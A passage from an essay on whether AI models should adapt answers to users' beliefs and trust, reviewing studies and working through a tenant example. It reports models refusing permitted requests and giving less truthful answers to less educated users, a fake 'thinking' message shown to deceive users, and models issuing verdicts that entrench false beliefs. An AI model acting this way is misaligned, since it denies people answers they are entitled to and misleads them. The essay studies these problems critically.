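Neither version of the facts is acceptable, since one hides a debt from her and the other frightens her into staying. A developer should therefore rule out having the assistant change the facts to suit a user's beliefs about it. The assistant should still take into account facts about her situation, such as whether her partner's name is on the lease, because they may change the correct answer about giving notice.

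The assistant can match the tenant's tone and be kind to her while leaving the decision to her. Cheng and colleagues call a reply oracular if it supplies the judgment, decision or message itself, and they treat this as separate from how empathetic or informative the reply is. Warmth may have its own drawback, though, because people with warmer metaphors for AI asked for more verdicts.

### Adapting to reported trust

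Srinivasan and Thomason provide the best experimental evidence for compensating. Their software was poor at inferring trust, but they also tested what an adviser could achieve when given each person's level of trust. Thirty laypeople per condition answered school science questions, and 20 doctors per condition diagnosed patients from lists of symptoms. The simulated adviser was right 71% of the time, or 64% in a version that overstated its confidence.

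When the adviser did not adapt, trust strongly affected whether people accepted advice that differed from their first answer. In these cases, doctors switched to 26% of its wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when their trust was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% otherwise.

The researchers then had the adviser behave differently when a person's trust was below 5 or above 8 out of 10. The table compares those moments with the same moments for people whose adviser never adapted.

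| Trust | What the adviser added | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Reasons supporting its answer | Under-reliance fell by 13% to 31%, and accuracy rose by 10% to 19% |
| High | Reasons its answer might be wrong | Over-reliance fell by 10% to 23%, and accuracy rose by 8% to 20% |
| High | A ten-second pause before the person could decide | Over-reliance fell |
| Low | A ten-second message that the AI was thinking | No clear benefit |

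Over-reliance and under-reliance added together fell by as much as 38%. The ranges cover different tasks and versions of the adviser, and the researchers tried the pause and the "thinking" message only on the science questions.

Doctors were less accurate when the adviser gave supporting reasons for every answer than when it gave none. The researchers suspect that constant explanations expose people to so many misleading ones that they stop believing any. Giving reasons for doubt with every answer also helped less than giving them at well-chosen times.

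The approach also worked with a real language model. When their trust was high or low, people advised by a small Llama model were right 58.4% of the time without adaptation and 67.8% of the time with it. Under-reliance at low trust fell from 65.1% to 44.4%, and over-reliance at high trust fell from 56.4% to 42.4%.

In all these experiments, participants reported their trust, so the adviser never had to infer it. An assistant that had to guess would often give reasons for doubt to someone who already doubted it. The groups were small, and the comparison is less reliable than random assignment suggests, because an explanation at one moment could affect who reported low trust at the next. The experiments are good evidence that well-timed compensation helps, but they don't show whether a product could get the timing right.

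### Replies that are safe for most people

Another argument for adapting comes from research on user-specific safety. In *Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?*, Kim and colleagues (2025) define a reply as unsafe for a specific user if it is safe for the general population but creates a risk for a particular group. One of their examples is the question of how long a person can go without eating, which is harmless from a curious reader but potentially dangerous from someone with anorexia.

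One study gave 18 models a user's profile along with a request that was unsafe for that user, and the models refused only 18.6% of the time on average. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, refused 63.8%, but it also refused about 30% of such requests when they came from a healthy adult with no criminal record. These models date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence about current products. The test also counted only refusals as safe, so a model that answered with a careful warning would have failed.

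*Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025) rated the safety of advice on health and money instead of counting refusals. Another model scored each reply from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro twice, first without a profile of the user and then with one. For highly vulnerable users, the scores fell from 5 out of 7 ("safe") without the profile to 3 ("somewhat unsafe") with it.

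Letting users explain their circumstances helped only a little. When the researchers added up to five personal details to the question, the scores for highly vulnerable users rose from 3 to almost 4, about a point below what the replies scored without a profile. It hardly mattered whether professionals had picked the details as most relevant or users had said they would mention them, because the two lists were nearly the same. The researchers did not check the scores against expert judgment, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size.

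Real conversations show a similar gap. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, collected the ChatGPT histories of 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, including 15,555 conversations about health. For 5,657 of these, the person had revealed something relevant in an earlier conversation. A language model rated the risk of each of these conversations with and without that history. About a quarter of those rated low-risk without the history were rated high-risk with it, while only 6% to 10% of the high-risk ones became low-risk.

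The share of advice rated high-risk rose most for fitness, by 26 to 30 percentage points. Heavy lifting, for example, is fine for most people but not for someone recovering from surgery. In the high-risk cases the researchers examined, ChatGPT usually had the information it needed and used it to personalise its tone and content, but didn't add a warning or suggest seeing a doctor. They conclude that safeguards should depend on the information the system already has about the user. The ratings measure risk, not injuries. The donors were paid crowdworkers, so the figures do not describe whole countries.

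Giving a model the user's background can improve its replies. *When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (2026) tested this with eight models that interpret images as well as text, and reports higher safety scores for all of them. Some of that gain is built into the test, because one of its five scores measures how well the reply uses the background.

None of these studies rated replies against what users believed about the assistant. A user's ulcer can make a piece of advice wrong for her or a mistake more harmful, so it affects e and L in the cost formula. Her mental model affects u. The three are multiplied, so advice that ignores her ulcer is most dangerous if she also trusts the assistant like a calculator. That is a reason to consider her beliefs, but the evidence for adapting to medical facts is much stronger than for adapting to beliefs.

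### Does matching entrench a false belief?

If the assistant talks like a confidant to everyone who treats it as one, it gives them more reason to see it that way. Cheng and colleagues describe a loop in which models give verdicts, which leads users to ask for more, and users' approval of the replies feeds into the training of later models.

Their own experiment shows why developers who rely on immediate ratings will tend to match. They trained four small open models on pairs of replies in which the preferred one left the judgment to the user. When 200 people compared the new replies with the original oracular ones, they said the new ones would better help them develop their own interpretation, but they preferred the originals. Software that scores reply quality also gave its lowest marks to the models that had become least oracular.

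The reply to this objection is that adults may ask for an opinion, and that an assistant that always withholds one imposes its developer's view of how people should make decisions. Many of the people who donated their histories wanted some direction. Wanting an opinion is also different from holding a false belief. If the tenant wants an opinion, the assistant can give one and say that it has heard only her account, not her partner's. This would grant her request without encouraging her to think that the assistant knows them both.

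### Does compensating in secret manipulate people?

When an assistant compensates, it tries to influence how users think, often without their knowledge. One intervention in Srinivasan and Thomason's experiments deceived users by showing a message that the AI was thinking when it was doing no extra reasoning. The researchers hoped that distrustful users would take the advice more seriously. This did not work, but a more convincing deception might.

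OpenAI faced this objection in September 2025, when it began testing a system that moved sensitive and emotional messages in ChatGPT to a different model. Nield reports in *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* that many paying users were angry because they could not turn the system off or easily tell when it had switched models. One complained of "silent overrides" and "secret safety routers".

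Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, responded that the system switched models for individual messages, that the change was temporary, and that ChatGPT would say which model was active if asked (Willison, 2025). The Decoder points out that users would therefore notice a switch only if they asked, and that OpenAI had first presented the idea as a safeguard for "acute distress", a much narrower purpose.

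A short notice explaining that the assistant is handling the message with extra care, why, and how to change that would have answered much of this complaint. OpenAI might still have good reason to keep the safeguard on for someone in danger, but it would not need to hide it. Openness could weaken some interventions, since a user may resent being shown reasons for doubt if she knows it is because she seems too trusting. Srinivasan and Thomason did not test this. If an intervention works only while users are unaware of it, that is a good reason not to use it.

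### Who gets the worse answers?

Models already treat people differently without being told to, and not always in ways that protect vulnerable users. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024) tested three models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, by putting short user biographies before multiple-choice questions. All three gave less truthful answers to users with little education or limited English. Claude refused to answer less educated non-native speakers almost 11% of the time, compared with 3.6% when there was no biography. It told one of them that the question seemed "outside the scope of your life experiences".

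That refusal looks like an attempt to compensate. The researchers suggest that training may discourage a model from answering people it might mislead, even when it answers others correctly. They also warn that ChatGPT's memory could worsen these differences. An assistant that classed less educated users as too trusting could do the same on purpose, by giving them more warnings and fewer answers.

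These models are old, but newer work finds related problems. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025) reports that models recommended lower salaries to non-white applicants and applied different standards of medical care to people of different ethnicities with the same symptoms.

Models can also respond differently depending on whether users state their identity or only reveal it through their language. In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) had two small open models complete sentences about race, gender, religion and politics. The models refused more often when a user said he was Black. When the instruction was in African American or Singaporean English instead, refusals almost disappeared, but the answers were more negative in tone, especially on politics and religion. The researchers wrote the dialect prompts with help from a language model, so real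 speakers might get different results.

A developer can reduce such differences by deciding what an answer will say before adapting anything else. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation*, found that the accuracy of a Llama model's answers varied by up to 3.8% with the identity the user stated. The model's internal activity distinguished true answers from false ones about equally well across identities, so the model apparently did not always use information it had.

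One method first removes any personal detail that would not change the correct answer, and the model then answers the neutral question. An optional last step adjusts the presentation for the user, and the software discards the new version if its meaning has changed. Across four tests and three models, removing the irrelevant details cut the variation between identities by 77% on average. Telling the models to ignore identity was much less reliable, and on a test of harmful requests it increased the variation by 32%.

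An assistant could adapt to users' mental models in the same order. It could work out the notice period without looking at any profile, then decide how to present it. It would keep an ulcer in a question about fasting, because the ulcer changes the correct answer, but leave out the user's schooling, which does not. This method cannot settle whether to give the tenant a verdict on her relationship, because there is no neutral correct answer to compare the reply with.

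### Can users pretend?

People can also lie about themselves or leave things out. One example from In and colleagues is a convicted arsonist who asks how to start a fire quickly, but a real arsonist has no reason to mention the conviction. False or irrelevant background can make a dangerous request seem innocent. *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (2026) warns that an assistant drawing on stored personal details may misread a harmful request as legitimate because the request fits those details.

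The harm a false claim can do depends on how the assistant responds to it. If a tenant falsely says that she always checks her lease, the assistant may leave out a warning to check it, and the risk is mostly her own. If someone falsely claims to be a nurse to find out a lethal dose, another person may die. An assistant can therefore act on a claim it cannot check when doing so adds caution or removes only a minor protection, but it should not drop a serious safeguard on that basis. Developers can apply the same rule when the assistant infers a user's beliefs from her writing, since she could change how she writes to mislead it.

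### Is a changing assistant harder to learn?

Users learn when to trust a system partly from experience, and adaptation can make that experience misleading. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who has learned that an AI is reliable for elderly patients. Its developer replaces it with a version that is more accurate overall (98% instead of 95%) but makes its mistakes on elderly patients, and the doctor keeps trusting it for them.

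The researchers tested the idea with a game in which online workers judged whether objects were defective. For each object, a player could accept the advice of an AI called Marvin, gaining 4 cents if it was right and losing 16 if it was wrong, or work out the answer for no reward. At first, Marvin was right 80% of the time, so accepting everything earned nothing on average, and players made money only by learning where it failed, which might be on blue squares, for example.

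Halfway through 150 rounds, the researchers raised Marvin's accuracy to 85% for some players. These players did better if the improved Marvin made no new kinds of error, for instance if it failed only on small blue squares. If it did make new kinds of error, they had to learn its weaknesses again, so they did worse than players whose Marvin had never improved.

Bansal and colleagues call an update locally compatible with a user's mental model if the new version is right in every case where the user trusts the system and the old version was right. A globally compatible update is right in every case where the old version was, which makes it safe under any mental model but is a demanding standard. When they retrained a simple model for predicting hospital deaths on more data, it became more accurate overall, but it was right in only 40% of the cases that the old version had got right. They suggest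 penalising new errors during training, which can improve compatibility with little loss of accuracy.

An assistant that adapts may behave differently from one message to the next, which gives users even less chance to learn how it behaves. OpenAI's GPT-5 launched in August 2025 with software that chose a model for each request, and Fortune (2025) quotes a company founder: "When routing hits, it feels like magic. When it whiffs, it feels broken."

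Adapting warnings to the user is a particular problem. If an assistant warns about doubtful answers, a user can learn to check those. But if it also drops warnings for people it classifies as sceptics, a missing warning could mean either that the answer is reliable or that the assistant has misclassified the user. Two colleagues could then draw opposite conclusions from the same answer. It would be safer to base warnings only on the answer, and to let the user's beliefs affect only things she can see and change, such as how much explanation she gets.

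Local compatibility also offers a reply to the objection, because an assistant that knew what a user had learned to expect could avoid breaking those expectations. Bansal and colleagues propose the global standard partly because tracking each user's mental model may be too difficult. A consistent assistant is easier to learn than one that adapts based on unreliable tracking.

### What adapting is worth

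The invented figures for the lease question allow a rough estimate of the possible gain, using the original shares of 50% calculator believers, 30% search-engine believers and 20% sceptics. With perfect detection, the developer could omit the warning for sceptics, which would lower the average cost from 69.3 to 66.1.

| Policy | Average cost |
|---|---|
| Plain answer for everyone | 78.85 |
| Warning for everyone | 69.3 |
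| No warning for detected sceptics, with perfect detection | 66.1 |
| The same, but catching 80% of sceptics and mistaking 10% of calculator believers for them | 68.0 |
| The same, but catching 50% of sceptics and mistaking 20% of calculator believers for them | 70.25 |

Perfect detection saves only 3.2 per answer, about a third of the 9.55 that the developer already saved by choosing the better default. Detection errors quickly erase this gain, because leaving out the warning loses 25.5 when the user is a calculator believer and saves only 16 when the user is a sceptic, and there are more calculator believers. With these shares, the detector has to be about four times as likely to flag a sceptic as to flag a calculator believer just to break even. The calculation also leaves out the loss of privacy and the confusion that a changing assistant causes.

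The gain would be larger if the numbers of calculator believers and sceptics were closer to equal, because any single default would then serve many people badly. With 27% calculator believers, 43% sceptics and the same 30% of search-engine believers, perfect detection would save about 6.9 compared with either default.

The saving would also be larger if the assistant could do something better for sceptics than leave out the warning. Suppose that quoting the relevant clause of the lease cut a sceptic's r from 0.5 to 0.3 and raised u from 0.05 to 0.1. His cost would fall to 38.5 and the average to 63.3, a saving of 6.0. However, quoting the clause may help the other users too, in which case the developer should have the assistant quote it to everyone, which requires no detection.

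Higher stakes alone do not make detection more valuable. If the loss from a mistake exceeded about 12,700, the warning would help even the sceptics, so the developer should warn everyone. Adapting is most useful when a reply that helps one person seriously harms another, as with fitness advice after surgery or a judgement about a relationship.

### When to ask, when to adapt and when to keep the default

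LookOut, a program from the late 1990s, offers a useful way to decide whether to adapt. In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, Horvitz describes how it read a person's email and estimated the probability that they wanted to schedule a meeting. Depending on that probability and how bad a wrong guess would be, it did nothing, asked, or opened the calendar. Horvitz also recommended doing less when unsure, as LookOut did when it showed the whole week because it could not work out the day of a meeting.

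To decide between acting and doing nothing, LookOut compared their expected value. Acting is better if the probability of being right exceeds

**harm of acting wrongly ÷ (harm of acting wrongly + benefit of acting rightly)**

For the lease warning, the threshold is 25.5 ÷ (25.5 + 16), or about 61%. An assistant judging which of the two groups a user belongs to should drop the warning only if it is more than 61% sure that the user is a sceptic.

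Asking the tenant what she wants can be better than giving her either a verdict or a list of options. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a verdict on her relationship does her 50 units of harm if she would treat it as settling the matter, a list of options does 10 if she only wanted another opinion, and a question does 2. If p is the probability that she only wants another opinion, the expected harm is 10p from the options and 50(1 − p) from the verdict. Asking does the least expected harm when p is between 20% and 96%, provided that her answer is accurate. If she has heard the question so often that it does 8 units of harm, asking is best only between 80% and 84%, so the assistant should remember her answer for the rest of the conversation instead of asking again.

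A developer could combine these rules into a procedure:

1. Settle the facts first, using personal details only if they change the correct answer or the risk of acting on it.
2. If one reply is safe whatever the user believes, give that reply to everyone.
3. If her message reveals a false expectation that affects what she will do next, correct it openly.
4. If the best reply depends on what she wants, and a wrong guess would do more harm than an interruption, ask her.
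5. Adapt without asking only if the evidence passes the threshold, a mistake would be easy to undo, and the assistant tells her what it has changed and how to change it back.
6. Otherwise, keep the default.

For the notice period, the procedure stops at the second step, because the assistant can say that it answered from memory and that her lease settles the question. For "As I told you in spring", the procedure continues to the third step, where the assistant openly corrects the misunderstanding. For "Should I leave him?", the assistant should usually ask whether she wants an opinion or help weighing things up. But if she has said that she is afraid of him, the assistant should first tell her where she can get help, because she may need it tonight, whatever she thinks the assistant is.
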